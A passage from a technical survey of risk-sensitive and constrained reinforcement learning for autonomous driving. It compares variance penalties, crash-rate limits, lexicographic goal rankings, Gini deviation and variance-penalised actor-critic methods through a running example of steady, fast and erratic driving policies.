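where the approximation requires a small $p$ and an $r$ of at least $1/p$. At that size, $pr^2$ is at least $1/p$. With $p$ at one in a million and $r$ at a million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, although 999,999 trips in a million return between −1 and 1. With $r$ at ten million, the variance is about 100 million.

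The same is true of the fast policy on a smaller scale. Its crash is 100 points worse than its usual trip and has probability 1/100, so $pr^2$ is 100, close to the exact variance of 99.

The lemma is about the variance of the return, as in the running example, but the paper's introduction cites it for the variance of the gradient estimator. This estimator is the noisy direction in which a policy-gradient method moves the policy's parameters, calculated as the return multiplied by a term for how the action probabilities respond to the parameters. Noise in the return will usually make the estimator noisy too, though the lemma doesn't prove this. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would not help much because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. An agent also needs $1/p$ trips on average to see a single accident.

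They object to variance because it makes learning difficult, not because passengers dislike it. Their argument therefore supports taking crashes out of the reward, but not preferring a policy with less variable returns. The case for taking crashes out is weaker if the designer can sample accidents more often than they naturally occur, as Tamar and colleagues do for CVaR.

### Hard rules outside the learned part

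Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy into two parts. The learned part takes the traffic as input and outputs what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle indicating whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. This part learns by maximising expected reward.

A planner that does not learn then turns the Desires into a cost for every path the car could take over the next second. For example, a "give way" label adds nothing to a path's cost if the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner picks the lowest-cost path that satisfies some hard constraints. The car must stay on the roadway and must not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. The planner rejects paths that would lead to a crash, so the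 learned part cannot make the trip faster by causing one.

The constraints depend on the planner's predictions. In the earlier example, a van pulls out of a side road on 10% of trips. If the planner predicts that the van will wait, a path across the junction satisfies every constraint until the van moves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that their division always ensures functional safety, which seems too strong for a rule about predicted positions. They tried it on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and many have to cross to the opposite side. They used a proprietary simulator and proprietary data, describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and give no accident rate.

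Li and colleagues describe a related method, a safety layer, which replaces the learned action with the nearest action that keeps an estimated cost below a threshold. The cost estimate is also learned, so errors in it can let the layer allow an action whose true cost is above the threshold.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process puts the limit into the learning problem instead. It has several reward functions, as Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains. The agent maximises one of them, and the others restrict which policies it may use. For driving, let $C$ be 1 if a trip includes a crash and 0 otherwise, so that $E[C]$ is the probability of a crash. The problem is then

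$$\max_\pi E[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $d$ is the limit.

If $C$ instead counts the time steps a car spends in an unsafe state, $E[C]$ is an expected count, not a probability. It is never smaller than the probability of entering such a state, so a limit on it also limits the probability. But *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two constraints are not equivalent. A policy that is unsafe on 0.4% of trips, for five steps each time, has an expected count of 0.02. It meets a 0.5% limit on the probability but exceeds the same limit, 0.005, on the expected count.

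The table applies a limit of 0.5% on crashes to the running example.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Crash probability | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Erratic | 9 | 99 | 0% | Yes |
| Steady or fast, by a fair coin | 9 | 49.5 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Fast | 9 | 99 | 1% | No |

The limit separates the fast policy from the erratic one, which variance could not usefully do. It leaves the steady and erratic policies tied, so a designer who dislikes unpredictable journey times needs a further rule. Variance would work well for this, because it measures only variation in delay when neither policy crashes. The limit also gives no reason to prefer the steady policy to the coin toss, which crashes on one trip in 200, because both are within the limit and any extra safety doesn't count.

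### Adjusting the multiplier

The most common way to train under such a limit is to introduce a multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, and maximise

$$E[G] - \lambda\,(E[C] - d).$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which it raises when the estimated crash rate is above $d$ and lowers when the rate is below $d$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adopts a constrained formulation because shaping the reward alone gives no formal guarantee of safety. During training, though, $\lambda$ acts as an extra crash penalty. The designer states the crash rate she will accept and the algorithm finds the penalty, so she doesn't have to adjust it by hand.

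Finding the right multiplier does not always solve the problem. In the version of the example where the fast policy has a mean of 9.5 and one crash in 100 trips, the best choice under a 0.5% limit is a fair coin toss between the fast and steady policies. The coin toss has a mean of 9.25. The multiplier that balances the two policies is 50, since $0.01 \times 50$ cancels the fast policy's half-point advantage. At $\lambda = 50$, however, the objective is 9.25 for the coin toss, for always driving steadily and for always driving fast, even though always driving fast breaks the limit. Szepesvári makes the general point that the solution is one of the policies that maximise the objective at the correct multiplier, but that there can be infinitely many others.

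In the original tie, the steady policy meets the limit without losing expected return, so the correct multiplier is 0. At 0 the fast and steady policies score the same, though any positive multiplier would break the tie.

In the example with a mean of 9.5, the agent will tend to drive fast while $\lambda$ is below 50 and steadily while it is above. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that this kind of oscillation and overshoot leads agents to violate the limit during training. The usual update responds only to the accumulated excess cost, so they add terms for the current excess and its rate of change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that both kinds of update still oscillate and often break the limit. They report that their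 own controller reduces violations by up to 74%.

Choosing actions at random is also awkward in driving. Szepesvári observes that random choices make it harder to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it, but that the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best random one. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. However, the amount of randomness can be small. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single crash limit, the agent therefore has to choose at random between two actions in at most one state.

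The best policy can also depend on where trips start, because the limit applies to an average over all trips. A fleet that expands into a quiet suburb lowers its average crash rate, and the same limit then permits more risk in the city centre.

### Putting safety first in a ranking

A designer can rank her objectives instead of fixing a limit, comparing policies first by crash probability and then by expected return only if the crash probabilities are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives such a ranking from axioms. It assumes that one outcome is so bad that any positive chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Preferences that also satisfy the usual axioms apart from continuity can then be represented by assigning each outcome a pair of numbers, $(0, u)$ for a safe outcome with utility $u$ and $(-1, 0)$ for the unsafe one.

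Averaging the pairs gives $(0, 9)$ for the steady and erratic policies and $(-0.01, 9.9)$ for the fast one. The fast policy loses on the first number, so the second doesn't matter. It would lose even if its other trips returned 1,000 and it crashed once in a billion trips. The designer doesn't need to choose a score for a crash, such as −90. The coin toss between steady and fast also loses to the steady policy, a result that a 0.5% limit could not ensure. But the steady and erratic policies are still tied.

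A ranking satisfies the independence axiom, which a crash limit violates. As a result, Shakerinava and colleagues can prove that, under a condition similar to discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. But a ranking violates continuity, as the variance tie-breaking rule does. If safety ranks first, the agent would accept any delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash.

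This is a serious defect in traffic, because almost every decision slightly changes the probability of a crash. A car that strictly followed the ranking would stay parked. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the ranking suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### A driving agent with five ranked goals

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with the same main title, describes a driving agent built on a looser ranking of goals. In order, the goals are safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. One neural network estimates quantiles of each goal's future return.

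To choose an action, the agent starts with safety. It puts the quantile estimates on a common scale and forms an ideal distribution by taking the best value of any action at each quantile. An action's score is the negative of its average distance from this ideal. If two scores differ by more than a tolerance, the agent discards the lower-scoring action. It then moves to the next goal with the remaining actions, and picks at random among those left at the end. In the full version, the learning targets for each goal also use only the actions that have not been discarded.

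Abouelazm and colleagues call the comparison quantile dominance and present it as using the whole distribution instead of one statistic. However, no action is ever above the ideal, so the distance is just the mean of the ideal minus the mean of the action's quantiles. The ideal cancels when the agent compares two actions:

$$\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(b) = \text{mean of } a\text{'s quantiles} - \text{mean of } b\text{'s quantiles}.$$

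If every action and quantile is scaled equally, the method compares expected returns. Suppose total return were the only goal and the agent used 100 quantiles. The steady policy is 1 point below the ideal at 99 of them, and the fast policy is 99 points below it at only one. Both are 0.99 points below the ideal on average, so they tie. The separate safety goal can distinguish them in this agent, but the shape of the return distribution can't.

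The tolerance can bring back the trade-off that the ranking was meant to exclude. Suppose the safety goal scores a crash at −1 and everything else at 0, and the agent scales two actions' quantiles together. If one action has a 0% chance of a crash and the other has a 1% chance, the scaled difference between them is about 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent would treat the two actions as equally safe and choose between them using a lower-ranked goal. Abouelazm and colleagues had a good reason to introduce the tolerance, since strict priority can make a car stand still for a negligible gain in clearance.

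They tested the agent in the driving simulator CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights that it had not seen in training. The baselines were an Implicit Quantile Network (IQN), a standard distributional method trained on a weighted sum of the goals, and an ensemble version of it. They trained each agent three times. The table gives the percentage of test episodes with a collision at three traffic densities, relative to the maximum density.

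| Agent | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN | 24.8 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Ensemble IQN | 27.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| Ranked, mean-variance, tolerance 0.4 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Ranked, CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 44.8 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Ranked, quantile dominance, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 |
| Ranked, quantile dominance, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Same, but with ordinary learning targets | 13.6 | 27.7 | 33.5 |

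Ranking the goals clearly helped in dense traffic, where the version with a tolerance of 0.2 completed 63.7% of episodes, compared with 43.4% for IQN. In the lightest traffic, the difference in collisions is within the variation between IQN's runs. Abouelazm and colleagues consider the version in the second-to-last row their best, mainly because of its success rate. The version in the last row had fewer collisions at every density, by about two to four percentage points, but it left the road more often, which counts against the same safety goal.

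Comparing actions by mean-variance or CVaR within each goal did worse than plain IQN. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when a distribution is reduced to one number. That explanation is unlikely to be right if quantile dominance amounts to comparing means, since a mean is also a single number. More likely, variances and tails are harder to estimate, or a tolerance of 0.4 means something different for each measure. An agent that puts safety first still collides in a third of dense-traffic episodes, which shows that prioritizing safety achieves little when the agent can't predict which actions are safe.

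### Zero is out of reach, and any other limit is a trade-off

A designer might want to forbid crashes altogether. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies constraints that must hold with probability 1. The agent has a damage budget for each episode and tracks how much remains. For every action, it calculates the smallest budget that would cover the worst possible sequence of events, and it never takes an action that requires more than the remaining budget.

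The calculation depends on which events are possible, not how likely they are. With a budget of zero, a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash rules out an action just as an even chance does. This works if some actions are completely safe, as in a small grid. On a road with other drivers, probably no action is completely safe, not even stopping, so the agent would have no actions to choose from.

A limit above zero implies a penalty for each crash. In the example with a mean of 9.5, raising the limit from 0.5% to 0.6% lets the car drive fast on another 10% of trips and adds 0.05 points to the best mean. The implied penalty is therefore 50 points per additional crash, which equals the multiplier and comes on top of whatever the return already deducts. If the fast policy's mean rose to 12, the same limit would imply a penalty of 300 points, although a crash would do no more harm than before. A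 defender of expected return would call this inconsistent.

A supporter of limits can reply that people who share the road never agreed to count a crash as equal to some number of minutes, but may be able to agree on a level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes this approach by defining safety as meeting constraints that come from the people affected, and it prefers "has acceptable safety" to "safe". This is a good reason to state the limit openly, but it doesn't settle whether the limit should be one crash in 200 trips or one in 200 million.

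### Crashes that come together

A limit on the average crash rate also doesn't restrict how crashes cluster. The fleet described earlier, whose cars all share a crash rate of either 0% or 2%, would meet a 1% limit on its expected rate, but over a million trips it would have either no crashes or about 20,000.

Safety costs can vary just as much from one episode to the next. *Saute RL* (2022) compares the safety costs per episode of several methods during training on Car Goal, a simulated navigation task.

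| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Limit on the mean, with Stooke and colleagues' update | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on CVaR | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the mean lowered the average cost but left the worst episodes with higher costs than with no constraint. *Saute RL*, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state much as Castellano and colleagues do, nearly eliminated the costs. However, the comparison covers only one task and comes from the paper that proposes this method.

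Crashes can also cluster in one place or among one group of people. If 5% of a fleet's trips pass a particular school and one in ten of those ends in a crash, the fleet still meets a 0.5% limit as long as no other trip ends in a crash. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem within a single trip, where an agent can break a rule at particular moments while its total cost stays below the threshold. Li and colleagues also describe one response, which is to learn a separate multiplier for each state.

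*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* recommends separate limits on the risk to individuals and on the transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, in addition to any limit on total risk. Such limits would catch the crashes at the school, but each one needs its own crash rate estimate, based only on the trips that pass that place or involve that group.

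## What changes when the averages are only nearly equal

Designers estimate expected returns from data, so they rarely see an exact tie. Suppose a designer tests the fast policy on 10,000 trips. Its average return equals the steady policy's 9 only if exactly 100 trips end in a crash, which happens in about 4% of such tests. In about 49% of tests, fewer trips end in a crash, so the fast policy looks better and the tie-breaking rule selects it, however much its returns vary. For variance to affect the choice in practice, the designer has to accept a slightly lower mean in exchange for lower variance.

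### Two ways to trade mean for variance

One way is to set a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $m^*$ is the highest mean available, the designer looks for

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{Var}(G) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[G] \ge m^* - \varepsilon.$$

The other is the mean-variance objective,

$$\max_\pi \; E[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of points of expected return she will pay to remove one unit of variance.

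A tolerance lowers the expected return by at most $\varepsilon$ points per trip, plus any error in the estimated means. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, or 12 seconds of driving, the designer in the example would choose the steady policy unless the fast one had fewer than 80 crashes, which happens in about 2% of tests. However, she would give up as much as 0.2 points per trip for even a trivial reduction in variance.

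A tolerance can also make the choice between two policies depend on a third. Suppose one policy has a mean of 9 and no variance, and another has a mean of 9.4 and a variance of 50. Someone who picks the lowest-variance policy within 0.5 of the best mean chooses the first. If a third policy with a mean of 9.8 and a variance of 99 is added, the first is no longer within 0.5 of the best, so they choose the second, even though neither of the original policies has changed.

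The mean-variance objective avoids this because it scores each policy separately. But it sets no fixed limit on the loss of mean return, since she will give up as much as $\lambda$ times the variance removed. The version of the fast policy with a mean of 9.5 has a variance of about 100. With any $\lambda$ above 0.005, she prefers the steady policy and gives up half a point per trip on average. At $\lambda = 0.3$, she would give up as much as 30 points to remove the same variance.

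The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, mean returns grow by a factor of 10 and variances by a factor of 100, so she has to divide $\lambda$ by 10 to keep the same preferences. Luo, Liu and colleagues point out in *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) that rescaling rewards can therefore change which policy is optimal.

The two forms also treat random choices differently. With a tolerance of 0.25, the lowest-variance choice is a fair coin toss between the steady policy and the fast one with a mean of 9.5. Maximizing the mean-variance objective never requires a coin toss. A mixture's variance is at least the average of its policies' variances, so the mixture scores no higher than the better of its two policies.

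### Refusing a free gain

At $\lambda = 0.3$, a guaranteed return of 9 scores 9. Suppose the car earns 9 on every trip and, on half of them, also picks up a fare worth 10 points. Its return is then 9 or 19 with equal probability, so the mean is 14, the variance is 25 and the score is $14 - 0.3 \times 25 = 6.5$. A designer who chooses by this score turns down the fare, although accepting it never makes a trip worse.

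More generally, adding a bonus of $b$ points with probability $p$ to a certain return changes the score by

$$pb - \lambda p(1-p)b^2 = pb\,\big[1 - \lambda(1-p)b\big].$$

The change is negative when $b$ exceeds $1/(\lambda(1-p))$, which is about 6.7 points in this example.

Such choices can still occur when the means are only nearly equal. If the certain 9 comes with a 0.1% chance of an extra fare worth 100 points, the mean is 9.1 and the variance is 9.99. At $\lambda = 0.02$ the score is about 8.90, so the designer again prefers the plain 9. A tolerance of 0.1 or more leads to the same choice, but it limits the loss in mean return to the tolerance.

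With equal means, the problem cannot arise. Suppose that for every threshold $t$, the return $Y$ is at least as likely as the return $X$ to exceed $t$. The difference between their means is

$$E[Y] - E[X] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[P(Y > t) - P(X > t)\big]\,dt.$$

The quantity in brackets is never negative, so if the means are equal and the integral is 0, it must be 0 at every threshold. The two returns then have the same distribution and the same variance. A designer who uses variance only to break exact ties can never reject a return that is better in this sense, because any such return has a higher mean.

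Coherent risk measures rule out these choices at any mean, since monotonicity is one of their conditions.

### Idling after a run of green lights

A variance penalty can also make an agent waste points after a lucky start, as in Bowling and colleagues' example. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, gives a two-step example that limits variance instead of penalizing it. We can retell their example with traffic lights.

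A car can take a side street for a guaranteed return of 8, or a main road with traffic lights. Half the time it gets a run of green lights on the main road, which saves a minute. On the last stretch it can drive normally or idle at the kerb for a minute. If it always drives normally, its return is 10 after green lights and 9 otherwise, so the mean is 9.5 and the variance is 0.25.

If the designer wants the highest possible mean with no variance, a car that cannot remember the lights has to take the side street and earn 8. A car with a memory can take the main road and idle only after green lights, so it earns 9 on every trip. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use their example to show that remembering past rewards can improve the result under a variance limit. Memory does improve the result here by the designer's criterion, but on half the trips the car idles only so that its passengers arrive no earlier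 than they would have after red lights.

Under the mean-variance objective, how much time the car wastes depends on $\lambda$. If a lucky trip returns $g$ points more than an unlucky one and each is equally likely, the gap adds $g/2$ to the mean and $g^2/4$ to the variance. The score therefore changes by $g/2 - \lambda g^2/4$, which is highest when $g = 1/\lambda$. If the gap is larger than this, a car that can idle for any length of time will idle on lucky trips until the gap shrinks to $1/\lambda$.

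With $\lambda = 0.1$, a car following the erratic policy, whose two returns differ by 19.9 points, idles for 9.9 minutes whenever the short cut is clear. This lowers its mean return from 9 to 4.05. The car would do better to switch to the steady policy if it could, but on a journey with no reliable route it would idle. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the limit is 100 points, so the car never idles.

A small tolerance limits the waste but does not remove it. If the main road's mean is allowed to fall from 9.5 to 9.4, the lowest-variance policy idles after one in five runs of green lights. This reduces the variance only from 0.25 to 0.24.

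Leaving the running total out of the state does not always prevent this waste, because the elapsed time may also reveal how lucky a trip has been.

### Why the search becomes hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that finding a policy with both a high enough mean and a low enough variance is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for this, or for checking deterministic policies against a set of constraints.

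The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, which the paper calls subset sum. The problem is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. The proof turns any such list into a decision process. In driving terms, half of all trips end at once with a return of 0. The other trips pass one junction for each number on the list, and at each junction the car chooses to gain or lose that number of points.

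Since half the trips return 0, a policy has zero variance only if the rest return 0 too. The gains and losses at the junctions must therefore cancel, which is possible only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums. With 3, 5, 6 and 8, the car can gain 3 and 8 and lose 5 and 6. With 40 junctions there are about a trillion combinations of gains and losses. An efficient method for deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists would also solve the puzzle efficiently.

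The tie-breaking rule makes the same decision process trivial, because only the policy that gains points at every junction has the highest mean. In larger problems several policies may share the highest mean, but minimising variance among them can be converted into an ordinary Markov decision process, as the earlier calculation with two routes showed. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note that many earlier studies of variance relied on this conversion.

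Allowing even a tiny difference between the means makes the problem hard again. With the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, the highest mean is 11, because the car gains all 22 points on half of its trips. If we divide the four numbers by a million, the highest mean is 0.000011, and a zero-variance policy has a mean within 0.000011 of it. The puzzle is as hard as before, because dividing every number by the same amount doesn't change whether the groups balance. Requiring equal means doesn't help either if those means are below the highest. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem stays hard when the mean has to be exactly 0.

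These results concern the worst case, and some practical problems are easier. Suppose every reward is a whole number between −60 and 60 and a trip has 60 steps. The running total then has at most 7,201 possible values, few enough to add to the state. The mean return and the mean squared return both become weighted sums over the possible final totals, so linear programming can find the smallest mean squared return for a given mean. (Linear programming is a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.)

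To approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance, Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range of possible means into narrow intervals. In each interval they minimise the mean of the squared return and subtract the square of the mean. They can make the errors in both mean and variance as small as they like, but the running time grows with the size of the rewards, not just their number of digits. If the policy may depend only on the time and the original state, the problem remains hard even when all the numbers are small.

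### Estimating the variance from sample trips

Policy-gradient methods avoid this search, but they may not find the best policy. Since $\mathrm{Var}(G) = E[G^2] - E[G]^2$, the direction that changes the variance fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Var}(G) = \nabla_\theta E[G^2] - 2E[G]\,\nabla_\theta E[G],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The agent can estimate the first term from one batch of trips by weighting each trip's actions by its squared return. The second term multiplies two averages. If both come from the same trips, the same luck affects both and biases the product, so the agent needs two separate batches.

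Luo and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this double sampling. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) keep running estimates of the mean and variance, update them faster than the policy, and apply a penalty only when the variance exceeds a threshold. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013) impose a variance limit with an adjustable multiplier and estimate the gradient by slightly perturbing the policy's parameters. Xie and colleagues (2018) replace the squared mean with the maximum of $2yE[G] - y^2$ over an extra variable $y$, so the agent no longer has to multiply two estimates.

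All of these methods still use squared returns, which can make learning unstable. Raising the award for arriving from 60 to 120 points raises the steady policy's return on every trip from 9 to 69 and its square from 81 to 4,761, but the variance is still 0. The larger squares cancel in an exact calculation, but they add noise to estimates from a limited number of trips.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze where each move gives a reward of −1. The short path crosses a square that instead gives −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 40%, 20% and 40%. The mean reward there is −1, the same as on any other square, but the variance is 156.8. A slightly longer path avoids this square. When the reward for reaching the goal was 20, the ordinary mean-variance gradient with separate batches performed well. When Luo and colleagues raised that reward to 40, which leaves the variance of both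 paths unchanged, this method and the other two return-variance methods they tested did worse.

### Penalising the variance of each step

Bisi and colleagues (2020) proposed penalising the variance of the rewards at individual steps instead. Divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, this is an upper bound on the return variance. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021) simplified the method by replacing each reward $r$ with

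$$r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y,$$

where $y$ is the current average reward per step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise the new reward, and the method updates $y$ as the policy changes.

However, variation between steps is a poor guide to variation between trips. The steady policy's return never varies, but its rewards per minute have a variance of about 69, mostly because of the arrival award. A designer could lower this variance by spreading the award over the journey, but that would not benefit the passenger.

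The new reward can be negative even when the agent reaches its goal. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the first two terms turn the steady policy's arrival award of 60 into $60 - 0.02 \times 3600 = -12$. The same happened in the maze, where Luo and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.2$. At the start of training, a goal reward of 20 became about −61, which was still better than wandering for the full 100 steps. A goal reward of 40 became about −282, so the agent did best by never reaching the goal.

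Xia and Ma use a per-step measure for processes that run indefinitely. They minimise $\lambda$ times the long-run variance of the reward at each step, minus its long-run average. Like Han and colleagues' method for return variance, their algorithm measures squared distances from a fixed number $y$ instead of the mean, and then searches for the best $y$. For a fixed $y$, each step has a cost of

$$\lambda(r - y)^2 - r,$$

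which depends only on the current state and action. An ordinary method can find the policy with the lowest average cost.

As $y$ changes, the best policy stays the same over intervals and switches only at certain points. Xia and Ma use this to discard policies that cannot be optimal, and prove that their algorithm reaches the best policy after finitely many rounds. To their knowledge, it is the first efficient algorithm to do so. Gradient methods can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The guarantee applies to rewards per step, so it suits a process whose output should stay steady. It does not help a designer who wants separate trips to have similar total rewards, because the squared distance of a total from $y$ depends on all the rewards so far.

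### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues proposed another replacement for variance in 2023. Gini deviation is half the average distance between the returns of two independent trips, $G_1$ and $G_2$, under the same policy:

$$D(G) = \tfrac{1}{2}E\big[\,|G_1 - G_2|\,\big].$$

Variance is half the average squared distance between two independent samples of the return $G$. The Gini deviation $D(G)$ uses the absolute distance instead, so doubling every reward doubles it, and the units of reward no longer affect the choice of $\lambda$ in the objective $E[G] - \lambda D(G)$.

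To learn with this objective, the agent runs a batch of trips and sorts them by return. It then uses the gaps between neighbouring returns to estimate how the Gini deviation changes with the policy, without squaring returns or running a second batch. The method needs many trips for each update (50 in the maze), which Luo and colleagues list as its main limitation.

In the maze, the agent using Gini deviation was less sensitive to the larger goal reward than the variance-based methods were. Luo and colleagues also used a lunar-lander test much like Luo and Delage's, where landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 90. The three methods based on return variance did not learn a reasonable policy, and the per-step method never learned to land. The Gini deviation agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often.

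They also added noise to parts of three simulated robot tasks. Their agent earned more reward than agents using return variance and spent less time in the noisy regions. The per-step method also learned to avoid these regions, but it failed in two other tasks where the noise decreased as the robot moved forward.

Gini deviation also reduces the problem of refused gains. The mean minus $D(G)$ is the average of the lower of two independent returns, which an added bonus can never reduce. The objective therefore never penalises a free gain if $\lambda$ is at most 1. In the maze, though, Luo and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.2$. At that value, an agent with a guaranteed return would refuse any bonus, however large, if its probability were below one in six.

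For driving, a larger problem is how little weight it gives to rare crashes.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 9 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Erratic | 9 | 99 | 4.975 |

Two fast trips usually have the same return, so the average difference between them is small even though a crash changes the return by 100 points. A designer who broke ties by Gini deviation would therefore clearly prefer the fast policy, which sometimes crashes, to the erratic one, which is only late. Squaring makes variance hard to estimate, but it is also the main reason a crash has a large effect on variance. The experiments could not reveal this weakness of Gini deviation because their noise was symmetric and frequent.

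### A variance penalty without a second critic

Many recent methods are actor-critic algorithms, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their expected returns. Variance-penalised versions often train a second critic to estimate the variance. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, September 2026) removes the second critic and calculates the penalty from the value estimates.

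Random scaling and bootstrapping are two ways to measure uncertainty in the agent's value estimates. Random scaling measures how much each estimate has moved around its running average since training began. Bootstrapping keeps ten extra copies of the estimates, each of which learns from a random half of the agent's experience, and measures how much the copies disagree. The algorithm caps the result, multiplies it by a penalty weight and subtracts it from the estimated value of each action.

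Neither quantity is the variance of the return. Disagreement between the copies mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, as in Hoel and colleagues' ensemble, so it can shrink during training even if trips remain just as variable. Panda and colleagues prove that training converges as long as the penalty stays within a fixed bound, even if the penalty is inaccurate. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the final policy has low return variance, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

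In their first test, the expected returns are nearly equal. An agent crosses a 12 by 12 grid to a goal worth 50 points. Squares in the middle give random rewards with the same mean as the other squares, so the only disadvantage of going around them is arriving later. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step lowers the return by at most half a point. In a simple version without an actor, random scaling reduced the return variance by 83%, from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. The full actor-critic matched or beat an earlier version with a second critic. In a continuous version of the task, the variance fell by 40–50%.

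Panda and colleagues chose the penalty weight in the actor-critic comparison by finding the setting with the lowest return variance among those that lowered the mean return by at most 5%. The algorithm trains with a penalty, but the final choice of weight uses a tolerance. Combining the two is sensible because the same weight means something different for each way of calculating the penalty, while a 5% loss of mean return is easy to interpret.

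They also simulated the manufacture of superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 production-line measurements, and added noise that grows near the limits of the controls. The table gives the results with random scaling, each from 400 test runs.

| Penalty weight | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
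| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues select a weight of 0.01, which reduced the return's standard deviation by 63% and its mean by 3.8%. The mean fell by about 0.057 points per unit of variance removed. This weight also reduced variation in the wire's critical current, the most it can carry without resistance, by 74% late in each run. But a weight of 0.1 gave the same standard deviation of return with a higher mean. Panda and colleagues describe a weight of 1 as worse on both mean current and spread, yet no other weight in their results has both a higher mean current and a lower standard deviation. A weight of 1 also has the best average over the worst 10% of runs, so a designer who cares most about bad runs would choose it.

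The 63% reduction also depends heavily on the baseline. The agent with no penalty had a standard deviation of 6.78 in the random scaling experiment but 4.48 in the matching bootstrapping experiment, although with a weight of 0 the two agents should differ only by chance. Both methods reached 2.52 at their best settings, so measured from the lower baseline, random scaling's reduction would be 44%, the same as bootstrapping's. With bootstrapping, a weight of 0.01 raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55. A designer should therefore check the spread of returns in separate test runs instead of relying on the penalty used in training.

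## What training and testing do with equal averages

When an agent learns from expected return alone and two policies tie, the details of the learning algorithm determine which one it learns. Some of these details push the agent towards steady returns and others towards variable ones, and a designer who hasn't considered variance may not notice. Ordinary tests may not show which kind of policy the agent learned either, because they rarely include enough trips.

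### How an early loss stops the sampling

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly faces the same choice and learns only from the payoffs of the actions it takes. The agent uses a common algorithm called $\varepsilon$-greedy. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest average payoff so far. With a small probability $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, it instead picks at random from all the actions, so that it keeps learning about the others.

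They call such an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it chooses actions with equal expected payoffs equally often. Suppose the choice is between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1. Although the algorithm doesn't use variance explicitly, they prove that its probability of choosing the certain payoff approaches one if $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite.

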